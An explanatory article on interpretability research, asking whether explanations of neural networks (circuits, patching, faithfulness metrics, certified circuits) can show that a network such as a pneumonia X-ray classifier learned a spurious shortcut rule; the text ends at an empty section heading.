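# Can Interpretability Explanations That Predict a Network's Behaviour Show That It Learned the Wrong Rule?

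## What is a wrong learned rule, and what does it mean for an explanation to predict it?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers until the network gives the right answer on most of a set of examples, but nobody writes down the rule it ends up following. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), recounts that when Rumelhart and colleagues popularised the standard training method in 1986, they could inspect every weight of their small networks by hand. An ordinary X-ray classifier from 2018 had 6,963,081 parameters, too many to inspect that way.

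In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained that classifier on chest scans pooled from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans, so a model could do well by identifying the hospital system, without using any evidence from the lungs. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking the scans by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana.

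The intended rule, which the designers wanted the network to learn, is to judge a lung scan by the lesion, the visible trace of disease. The learned rule is the relation between input and output that the network actually follows, both on scans like its training data and on scans unlike them. A hospital's mark in the corner of the image is a spurious cue because it correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not make that answer right.

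### A wrong answer and a wrong rule

A network can be right on every test scan by following the mark. It can also follow the intended rule and still miss a faint lesion. So counting errors is a poor way to find out which rule a network learned, and Zech and colleagues have an experiment that brings this out. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied only how the pneumonia cases fell between the two. With 5% pneumonia at both, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 at home and 0.641 in Indiana. Judged at home, the network with the better score is the one with the worse rule. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia scans, so the two Indiana figures are rough and their error ranges overlap. The gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large for that to explain.)

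A simplified version of the real case shows why training does not settle the matter. In this version, every training scan with a lesion carries the mark and no other scan does.

| Scan | Judging by the lesion | Judging by the mark | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, mark | pneumonia | pneumonia | yes |
| No lesion, no mark | healthy | healthy | yes |
| Lesion, no mark | pneumonia | healthy | no |
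| No lesion, mark | healthy | pneumonia | no |

Training adjusts the parameters according to the network's errors. Neither rule makes any errors on the first two rows, so training on them does not favour either rule. Testing on held-out scans does not distinguish the rules either, because those scans fall in the same two rows. The rules give different answers only on the last two rows, the contrast inputs.

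Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, created this situation deliberately. Their training images showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance once the researchers moved the objects. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have learned the location rule. All three rules fit the data, so the network's design determined which one it learned. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it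 can return many networks with equally strong scores on held-out data, and documents such networks behaving very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) quantifies underspecification as the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

In real data, the cue and the answer are rarely linked so tightly, so a researcher can find contrast inputs among existing scans. Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, is the standard example, because doctors treat it with a chest drain that shows on the scan. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without.

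A wrong rule can still work at a new hospital. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a shortcut fails when someone removes the cue, reverses it or takes the network to a new place, but the drain rule may survive the move because drains go with collapsed lungs nearly everywhere. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use. In an emergency department, where nobody has inserted a drain yet, it would miss the patients who need one. The rule is wrong because it doesn't serve the designers' purpose, which no accuracy figure measures.

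The problem also appears in newer and larger networks. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits a disease into a clean chest scan. In every diagnostic model the study tested, including two large pretrained ones, adding one disease changed the predicted probability of all the others. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. The study concludes that all the models likely use shortcuts. That seems reasonable, though some of these diseases do occur together and the editing may leave its own traces in the image.

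### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation here means a simpler account of a network that lets us predict the network's outputs or its responses to intervention.

Feature attribution, the most familiar kind of explanation, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output, usually shown as a heatmap over the image. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) list the common methods, from saliency maps to occlusion tests, which cover part of the image and record how the output changes. A bright patch over a mark in the corner of a scan suggests that the mark affected the output, but it doesn't show how the network used the mark.

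A circuit describes how a network works internally. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a sparse subgraph of the network's computation, meaning a small set of components, such as neurons, and the connections through which they influence one another. For the scan classifier, a circuit might consist of the few components that detect the mark and pass that information to the output.

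Single neurons can be hard to interpret because a concept is often spread over many of them. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then name each feature after the inputs that activate it, such as "text in the corner". Mueller and colleagues class this method as correlational. Finding a feature shows that the information is present, but showing that the output depends on it requires an intervention.

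The last kind of explanation states a short algorithm in human terms and matches its steps to internal states of the network. For the scans, the algorithm might be to identify the hospital, look up its pneumonia rate, and answer accordingly. To test the match, researchers take the internal state thought to represent "hospital" from a run on a Mount Sinai scan, insert it into a run on an NIH scan, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

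Two accounts of any of these kinds can describe different mechanisms, or internal steps, that compute the same rule. Determining whether the learned rule is wrong therefore requires less information than identifying the mechanism.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Most tests of an explanation change something inside the network and record the effect. Ablation replaces a component's activity with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input. Patching is more targeted and replaces the activity with a copy from an input the researcher has chosen. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites one component with the saved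 activity, and checks whether the answer shifts towards Paris. The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so a shift suggests that the component deals with the landmark rather than with English grammar. With scans, the researcher would use two images of the same lungs, one with the mark and one without.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the network. For circuits, Arora and colleagues compute it as a share:

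faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of the full network − score with everything ablated)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the network has two working parts, a mark-reader and a lesion-reader. Let the score be the network's preference for "pneumonia" over "healthy", averaged over scans that have both a lesion and the mark. The full network scores 4.5, and with every component ablated it scores 0.5. With only the mark-reader intact it scores 4.1, so the faithfulness of that circuit is (4.1 − 0.5) ÷ (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9. With only the lesion-reader intact it scores 3.7, which gives a faithfulness of 0.8. Both values are high, so someone who tested only one circuit would accept it as a good explanation, whichever one they tested.

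Arora and colleagues therefore add a second measure, completeness, which is the same share computed with the circuit ablated and the rest of the network kept. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, because ablating it should remove all of the behaviour. The mark-reader's completeness is 0.8, since the lesion-reader still works without it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) makes the general point that faithfulness establishes how much performance a circuit can support but does not show how much the intact model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this kind of redundancy in real language models, where "backup heads" are idle until a researcher disables the components that normally do the job.

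The choice of replacement also matters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that substituting an average removes only the information that varies across inputs and keeps what is constant. If every scan in the test set carries the mark, the mark-reader's average still contains the mark's signal, so replacing its output with that average will change almost nothing, however heavily the network relies on the mark. This kind of ablation can therefore miss a spurious cue that is present throughout the test data.

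Miller and colleagues also re-tested one of the best-studied circuits, which completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" in the language model GPT-2. The original study found that the circuit recovers 87% of the full network's preference for the right name. Other defensible ways of running the test gave figures above 100% or below 0%. Even with the method fixed, the circuit matched the network on average but differed from it on many individual sentences. A faithfulness score therefore means little without knowing the metric, the set of inputs and the kind of intervention used to produce it.

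### What an explanation may predict

"The explanation predicts the network" can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

An explanation may predict a network's outputs on familiar data, meaning inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In the simplified scan case, "it judges by the lesion" and "it judges by the mark" both do this without error, even though one of them is false.

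An explanation may predict outputs on unfamiliar data, such as a scan with a lesion from a clinic that doesn't stamp its images. The two accounts predict different outputs for this scan, so at least one must be wrong. This test doesn't require either account to mention the network's components.

An explanation may also predict how the network responds to internal intervention, such as how far the pneumonia score will fall if researchers overwrite a component's activity with its activity on an unmarked scan. Circuit research mostly tests this kind of prediction. It is not necessarily deeper than the other two kinds, because researchers usually run these interventions on familiar inputs, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results don't show how a network behaves outside the chosen set of prompts. A circuit can correctly predict the result of every intervention on marked scans while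 nobody knows whether it would do so on unmarked ones.

Examining a network's internals does not remove the ambiguity in the data, either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that translates into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that a neuron's activity makes the network choose the masculine form. The neuron could be a "doctor" neuron, in which case the network infers sex from profession, or a "male" neuron, in which case the network may be doing nothing objectionable. Both labels fit the training data equally well, and intervening on the neuron can prove that it influences the output without showing which label is right. A sentence with a male non-doctor or a female doctor is needed to tell them apart.

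### What a diagnosis may show

Achara and colleagues want methods that "detect, characterise, and ideally localise" the use of shortcuts. These three claims differ in strength. Detection shows that the learned rule is wrong. Characterisation identifies the cue or rule the network uses, and localisation identifies the components responsible for it.

The pneumonia study provides partial evidence of a wrong learned rule. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is a warning sign, but a weak one on its own, because the Indiana patients were all outpatients and most of the Mount Sinai scans came from inpatients. The experiment with engineered pneumonia rates is much better evidence. It kept the same hospitals and changed only how well the hospital predicted the disease, and the gap between performance at the home hospitals and in Indiana widened. This identifies the cue as something about the hospital,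 though the study could not determine exactly what. Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was correct on more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH scans, and for a typical NIH image, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The best-known detail, a heatmap highlighting a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, comes from this hospital-naming network, but Geirhos and colleagues attribute it to the pneumonia network. The heatmap shows that a network can detect the token, but not that the pneumonia network did. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* likewise notes that being able to decode hospital information from a network's internal states does not prove that the network relies on it.

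Localisation without detection is also possible. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found an attention head (a component that selects which parts of an image to draw information from) that focused on the corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the text with plausible tissue, the head's attention moved towards the lungs. They then ablated the head in a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed about as often for images on which the head had focused on the corner (4.9%) as for the rest (5.2%). When they ablated three suspect heads together, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%.

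Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components must carry the same signal, and that behavioural tests cannot detect the danger. They may be right, but the figures fit equally well with a classifier that does not use the corner text in its diagnoses. They first found the head in a network that was trained on ordinary photographs and had never made a diagnosis. After painting over the text, they measured where the head attended, not whether a diagnosis changed. It is still unclear whether any diagnosis depends on the head's reading of these marks.

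Often, several explanations of a network's behaviour pass the same tests equally well, even though they involve different components or different algorithms. This raises the question of what any one of them can show about the rule that the network learned.

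## How many different explanations can fit one network?

In a small enough network, researchers can count the explanations that pass the tests interpretability researchers normally use. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained miniature networks on logic functions, enumerated the candidate explanations and tested each one. Their main example was XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

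A full explanation of such a network consists of an algorithm and a mapping of the algorithm's steps onto the network. Researchers can look for either one first.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

The circuit-first strategy starts with a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own. The researcher tests the circuit by its circuit error, which measures how far its answers depart from that behaviour and is zero for a perfect circuit. The researcher then interprets the circuit by assigning logic gates, such as AND or OR, to its neurons and checking that the gates agree with the neurons' activity on every input.

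Researchers have a lot of freedom in that second step. For example, a neuron's activity might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the researcher counts any activity above 0.25 as "true", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75. The rest of the circuit may or may not rule out one of these readings.

In the algorithm-first strategy, the researcher picks an algorithm the network might be using, then searches for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1, checks whether the inputs are not both 1, and combines the two results with AND. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and combines those with OR. The test for a match is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patching experiments in which the network's output matches the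 algorithm's prediction.

To test the AND version, a researcher could run the network on (0, 0) and overwrite the neurons thought to hold "at least one input is 1" with their activity from a run on (1, 1). The algorithm then combines "at least one" from (1, 1) with "not both" from (0, 0). Both are true, so it predicts an output of 1. This test is demanding because neither original run outputs 1, so a network that outputs 1 after the swap is good evidence for the mapping.

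Even so, neither test left only one explanation. In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error. Each allowed 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 complete explanations. The algorithm-first search considered only two candidate algorithms and still found 159 perfect minimal mappings (those with no superfluous neurons). A forum post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, similarly argues that counterfactual tests rule out more explanations than observation or intervention alone, but leave a circuit's connections undetermined.

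### What makes the number rise or fall

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. It fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic functions at once, but more than one explanation still fit. Neither longer training nor added noise removed the problem. In a test with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the researchers found 3,209 circuits that passed.

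*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, looked for the conditions under which only one circuit fits a network, again using small networks on logic tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Simpler tasks led the network to settle on one causal pathway but also produced more redundant circuits for that pathway. Both studies are consistent with the idea that the number of explanations depends on spare capacity, since a wide network on a simple task has many more components than it needs.

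Networks that behave identically can also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. All 30 learned to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, with 100% accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the answer, as judged by patching, had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in 1.

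Preferring the sparsest explanation doesn't settle which one is right, because many can be equally sparse. The 159 XOR mappings, for example, were already minimal. Training networks to be sparse also helps little, as the workshop paper found only a weak correlation between such methods and uniqueness. A more basic problem is that a network need not use the smallest circuit that could do the job. Reading a mark in the corner of a scan, for instance, may take fewer components than recognising a lesion. If so, and a network contains circuits for both, a preference for small circuits will lead to the conclusion that the network judges by the mark, whether or not its answers depend mainly on the mark.

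### Circuits with little in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models have the same problem, using GPT-2 and the earlier task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. At the level of detail they used, GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections between components. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

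The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, whereas two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Using either circuit alone, with all other connections set to zero, the network chose the right name every time. In eight further tests, mostly of grammar, the overlap was at most 11% of the pair's combined connections, and accuracy was at least 91.3%. After 20 searches on the John-and-Mary task, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds similar redundancy among individual neurons, where more than one group can be sufficient for a task.

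Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Under their assumptions, a model's preference for one name over another is approximately a sum of small contributions from its connections. Tens of thousands of contributions can form so many subsets that some with hardly any members in common add up to nearly the same total. If the model favours the right name by a wide margin, small differences between the totals don't change its answer.

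This suggests that fewer explanations should fit when each must match more of the network's output, and one of their experiments supports that. When they used a different search method and rewarded circuits only for the right answer, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of its combined connections. When they rewarded circuits for matching the probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to its whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%.

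Chen and colleagues narrowed the connections shared by the circuits down to three, which form a path from the input to a component in the first layer, then to one attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output. With only these three connections, the network chose the right name 86.7% of the time. But none of them is indispensable, since removing any one from the intact network left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher.

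The paper takes this as evidence against essential components, a stronger conclusion than its results support. Removing any two of the three connections cut accuracy to about 31%, worse than guessing between two names. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, no circuit for the full task got above 80%. They found good circuits without the core only after splitting the sentences by whether the repeated name came first or second. But within each group the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could do well by following a rule such as "give the second name", which fails on the other group.

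### Does a different circuit mean a different computation?

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that much of this variety comes from the search and not from the network. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a copying task, in which a model given "A B C D … A B C" should continue with D. They took three samples of words from each of four frequency ranges and three from a mixed set.

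In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency range shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections. But the connections that the search picked for one range improved performance on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. As a check, the researchers trained small networks that used separate components for two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

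The circuits were imperfect substitutes for each other. In the largest model, circuits found with frequent words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while those found with rarer words scored 92.1% on frequent words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the frequent-word circuits, which seems plausible.

High overlap between two circuits is no better a guide to whether they agree than low overlap. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-built John-and-Mary circuit but had a faithfulness of 0%. To find out whether two circuits agree, a researcher has to run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

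### Seven choices and their effect

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, made that comparison for thousands of circuits, for a practical reason. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. If a circuit is to count as evidence, two competent analysts who study the same model with the same software should file compatible statements.

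Mahale used only GPT-2 and the John-and-Mary task and varied seven choices an analyst has to make, taking every option from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour sits in early, middle or late layers and whether few or many components carry it. Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The table shows this figure when all analysts agree on one of the choices.

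| Choice | What the analyst decides | Options | Pairs of statements that still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | how to score a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | what replaces the activity outside the circuit | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | what the search uses to rank connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | how well a circuit must score to be accepted | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corruption | how to alter the sentences that supply replacement activity | 4 | 70.9% |
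| Prompt variant | which version of the sentences to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed | which sentences enter the sample | 5 | 73.1% |

One of the seven discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour is in early layers and spread over many components. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is in late layers and in few components. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same model.

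Differences in size explain much of the conflict, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Among random circuits of equal size, 38.2% of pairs disagreed, so the searches do better than chance, but not well enough for a filing.

Analysts also choose a level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. In Google's Gemma-2 models, one search method returned identical component circuits for a Boolean logic task and the John-and-Mary task. Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except for two closely related sets of exam questions. So whether a circuit looks specific to its task can depend on the units the analyst uses to describe it.

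If Makou and colleagues are right, Mahale's conflicting statements might all describe circuits that do the same thing. Mahale tested this by checking, sentence by sentence, whether two circuits were both right or both wrong. They agreed on 60.3% of sentences, almost exactly the rate expected by chance, given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the rival circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

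But many of those circuits were poor. A third of them had only ten connections, and average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on circuit size. More than half qualified for the pool on comprehensiveness, a metric that scores a circuit by how much damage removing it does. A tiny circuit can score well on that metric without being able to perform the task alone. Because the intact GPT-2 gets nearly all these sentences right, whenever two circuits disagree, the one that is wrong has also failed to predict the network.

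The poor circuits don't explain the whole result, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, even where accuracy was high. The accurate circuits made few mistakes, but they made them on different sentences. The conflict with Makou and colleagues may also be smaller than it looks, because they varied the words and held the search method fixed, while Mahale varied the method. Mahale's study covers only one model and one task, and a planned replication on a Pythia model could change the numbers.

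For diagnosis, this disagreement in function matters more than the number of circuits. If a thousand circuits fit the scan classifier and all of them output "pneumonia" for a healthy scan with a hospital's mark, a researcher can pick any of them and reach the same conclusion about the rule. If only two circuits fit but they give different outputs for this scan, the diagnosis depends on which one the researcher's settings happened to produce. The 85 XOR circuits don't cause this problem, since they give the same output on all four possible inputs, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation.

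### Explanations can overfit too

Researchers derive a circuit from a set of example inputs, so the circuit can depend on accidental features of those examples, much as a network can learn spurious cues from its training data. Chen and colleagues found that one standard search method returned a different circuit when they changed only the names in the sentences. When Makou and colleagues drew new words from the same frequency range, only 1–2% of the connections specific to that range appeared consistently.

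*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) offers a guarantee against some of this. Its method works with any search algorithm. It makes 1,000 copies of the example set, deleting each example from each copy with a fixed probability, and runs the search on every copy. A component enters the certified circuit if the search selects it in nearly all runs. If the search neither selects nor rejects a component consistently, the method abstains and leaves it out.

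The theorem concerns edits to the example set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With 99.9% confidence, the decision on a certified component stays the same under any combination of up to r edits, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p), rounded down.

Let p be the probability of deleting an example and τ the share of runs that must agree. For photographs, the defaults are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. If someone replaces one photograph, 60% of the thinned-out copies will not contain it, so the change can't affect those runs. The share of runs that select a given component can therefore fall by at most 40 points, from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. After two replacements, only 36% of the copies would be unaffected, and a majority would no longer be guaranteed, so the default guarantee covers one edit. Covering more edits requires deleting more examples per run, which works if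 the set is large. The researchers report guarantees covering up to 59 edits.

The practical gains from certification are larger than the guarantee itself. For the class "digital watch", the uncertified circuit included neurons that respond to hands and wrists, while the certified circuit dropped these and kept the neurons for watch faces and dials. Across 100 classes of ordinary photographs, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy using about a third of the network's components, while uncertified circuits reached 83% using 70%.

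The guarantee doesn't make a circuit unique, since a different search algorithm may find a different certified circuit. It also doesn't exclude every spurious cue. If every photograph in the dataset shows the watch on a wrist, every thinned-out copy of the dataset will too, and neurons that respond to wrists can pass certification.

On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the full network got 7% right and the certified circuits got 94%. Anani and colleagues present this as better generalisation, but the test is lenient. Each circuit is tested only on photographs of its own class, so a watch circuit that always answered "watch" would score 100%. The circuits also fail badly as explanations of the network, because on at least 87% of the photographs they are right and the network is wrong. If the network does rely on wrists to recognise watches, but only some of the examples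 show a wrist, certification can remove from the explanation the cue that a researcher was looking for.

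## Can explanations that disagree about the mechanism agree that the rule is wrong?

They can, if the rule is judged only by the network's outputs. A network relies on a spurious cue if changing only that cue changes its answer, as when adding the hospital's mark to a healthy scan changes the answer to "pneumonia". Two explanations that predict the same outputs with and without the mark must therefore agree on whether the network relies on it, even if they describe different mechanisms.

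Two explanations can agree that the classifier ignores the mark and both be wrong. To show that they are right, at least one of them has to match the network's behaviour on the contrast inputs. If it does, any other explanation that makes the same predictions on those inputs is also right about the cue.

### Four explanations of one small network

The simplified scan example has two features, c for the lesion and s for the mark, each of which is 0 or 1. The training data contains only the (c, s) pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The intended rule is to output c, but suppose the network has learned to output s.

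| | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Matches in training | Matches on contrast inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| "Output s" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| "Negate s, then negate the result" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| "Output c" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| "Output c AND s" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

All four explanations predict the network's output perfectly on the training data. "Output s" and the double negation describe different mechanisms, because only the double negation has an intermediate step, but a researcher who used either would conclude that the network follows the mark. A researcher who used "Output c" would conclude that the network learned the right rule, even though it is wrong on every contrast input.

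The explanation "output c AND s" gives a partly correct diagnosis. It correctly predicts that the network will miss a lesion on an unmarked scan, so the researcher would correctly conclude that the rule is wrong. But it also predicts "healthy" for a healthy scan with the mark, where the network outputs "pneumonia". The researcher would therefore expect missed patients but no false alarms, and wouldn't notice the mistake without testing both kinds of contrast input.

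### How much error can a diagnosis tolerate?

Explanations rarely match real networks perfectly, so the argument needs an approximate version. A contrast pair is two inputs that differ only in the cue, such as the same scan with and without the mark. The flip rate is the share of contrast pairs on which the network gives two different answers.

Take N contrast pairs, with no input in more than one pair, and suppose that the explanation and the network give different outputs on a share e of these 2N inputs. They can disagree about whether the answer flips within a pair only if their outputs differ on at least one of its two inputs. Their outputs differ on 2N × e inputs. Each of these belongs to a single pair, so they affect at most 2N × e of the N pairs. Dividing by N gives

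|network's flip rate − flip rate the explanation predicts| ≤ 2e.

If e is 5% and the explanation predicts that the mark flips 60% of diagnoses, the true figure is between 50% and 70%. A researcher could therefore be confident that the classifier relies on the mark without knowing whether the explanation describes the mechanism correctly.

The small network reaches the worst case that the bound allows. The explanation "output c AND s" is wrong on one of the four inputs, so e is 25%. The network's answer flips in both pairs, but the explanation predicts a flip in only one, so the actual and predicted flip rates differ by 50 percentage points.

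Each input must appear in only one pair. Suppose a researcher compares one unmarked scan with ten copies of it, each with a mark in a different place. That makes ten pairs from eleven scans. If the explanation is wrong only about the network's output on the unmarked scan, its error rate e is about 9%, but it is wrong in all ten pairs about whether the mark flips the output.

The researcher also needs to measure e on the contrast pairs rather than on the whole dataset. Suppose that contrast inputs make up 1% of a dataset and that the classifier always follows the mark. The explanation "it judges by the lesion" agrees with the classifier on 99% of the scans, but it predicts a flip rate of 0% when the true rate is 100%. If each contrast input is paired with one ordinary scan, the explanation is wrong on half of the inputs in the pairs, so the bound 2e is 100%, which rules nothing out. Because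 these pairs would make up only 2% of the dataset, the researcher would need overall agreement of at least 99.9% to guarantee, from that figure alone, that the predicted flip rate is within 10 points of the true one.

### Explanation as statistical inference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework that makes this dependence on the test inputs explicit. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that apparently responded to human emotions. Interpretability has similar false positives. When Méloux and colleagues applied common methods to a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, they still found internal patterns that seemed to track whether a film review was positive.

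They propose treating an explanation as a simplified model that researchers estimate from data. Researchers must first specify which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to score its errors. The best explanation has the lowest average error over those questions. The task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves that error, or if all those that do are equivalent by a standard fixed in advance.

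For the small network, this means that whether one explanation is uniquely best depends on what a researcher asks. All four explanations tie when asked to predict outputs on the training inputs, because none makes an error. For outputs on the contrast inputs, "output s" and the double negation tie for first place, which is harmless because they give the same diagnosis. To separate them, the researcher would have to ask about internal steps, for instance what happens when someone overwrites the intermediate result.

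The paper also recommends that researchers report their uncertainty instead of a single best explanation. For a diagnosis, the useful figure would be the range of flip rates predicted by all the explanations that pass the tests. That range can be narrow even when thousands of explanations pass, but only if the tests include contrast inputs. If the tests use only the training data, the range across the four explanations is 0% to 100%, which illustrates the paper's warning that equally good explanations can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data.

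### Does an explanation have to describe the real mechanism?

The argument so far assumes that correct predictions are enough, which is contested. In their study of XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, which they trace to the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. On this view, researchers should judge an explanation by what it lets them predict, control or decide, and several incompatible explanations can all be good.

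Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as biologists can study cells, organs or whole animals without one level being the real one. A good division supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes the realist side. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activity layer by layer. By the second standard, the double-negation explanation is a bad one for a network that simply copies s, although it never makes a wrong prediction.

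People who want an explanation to do more than predict outputs correctly have a practical reason. Someone who trusts a prediction only because earlier predictions came true has no insight into why they were right. If an explanation captures how the network works, there is some reason to expect it to hold on inputs that nobody has tried, which is an advantage when contrast inputs are scarce.

Explanatory faithfulness, as they define it, is also relative to a set of data. On the training inputs, the label c fits a unit that carries s in the small network as well as the label s does, just as the neuron could stand for "doctor" or "male". A realist therefore needs contrast inputs as much as a pragmatist does.

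A realist could also object to defining reliance by outputs. Suppose one component of the scan classifier detects the mark and raises the pneumonia score, while another detects it and lowers the score by the same amount. The network processes the mark, but adding it to a scan doesn't change the score. By the definition used here, the network doesn't rely on the mark. This seems right for diagnosing a wrong rule, because the mark affects no patient's result. If the two effects didn't cancel on some scans, adding the mark would change the outputs for those scans, and the definition would count that as reliance.

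Pragmatists and realists disagree less about which experiments to run than about what the results mean. Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and how a network breaks down, because these can reveal which algorithm it uses. A pragmatist can therefore treat a test on contrast inputs as evidence about the rule, and a realist can treat it as evidence about the mechanism as well.

### The dispute over "interpretability illusions"

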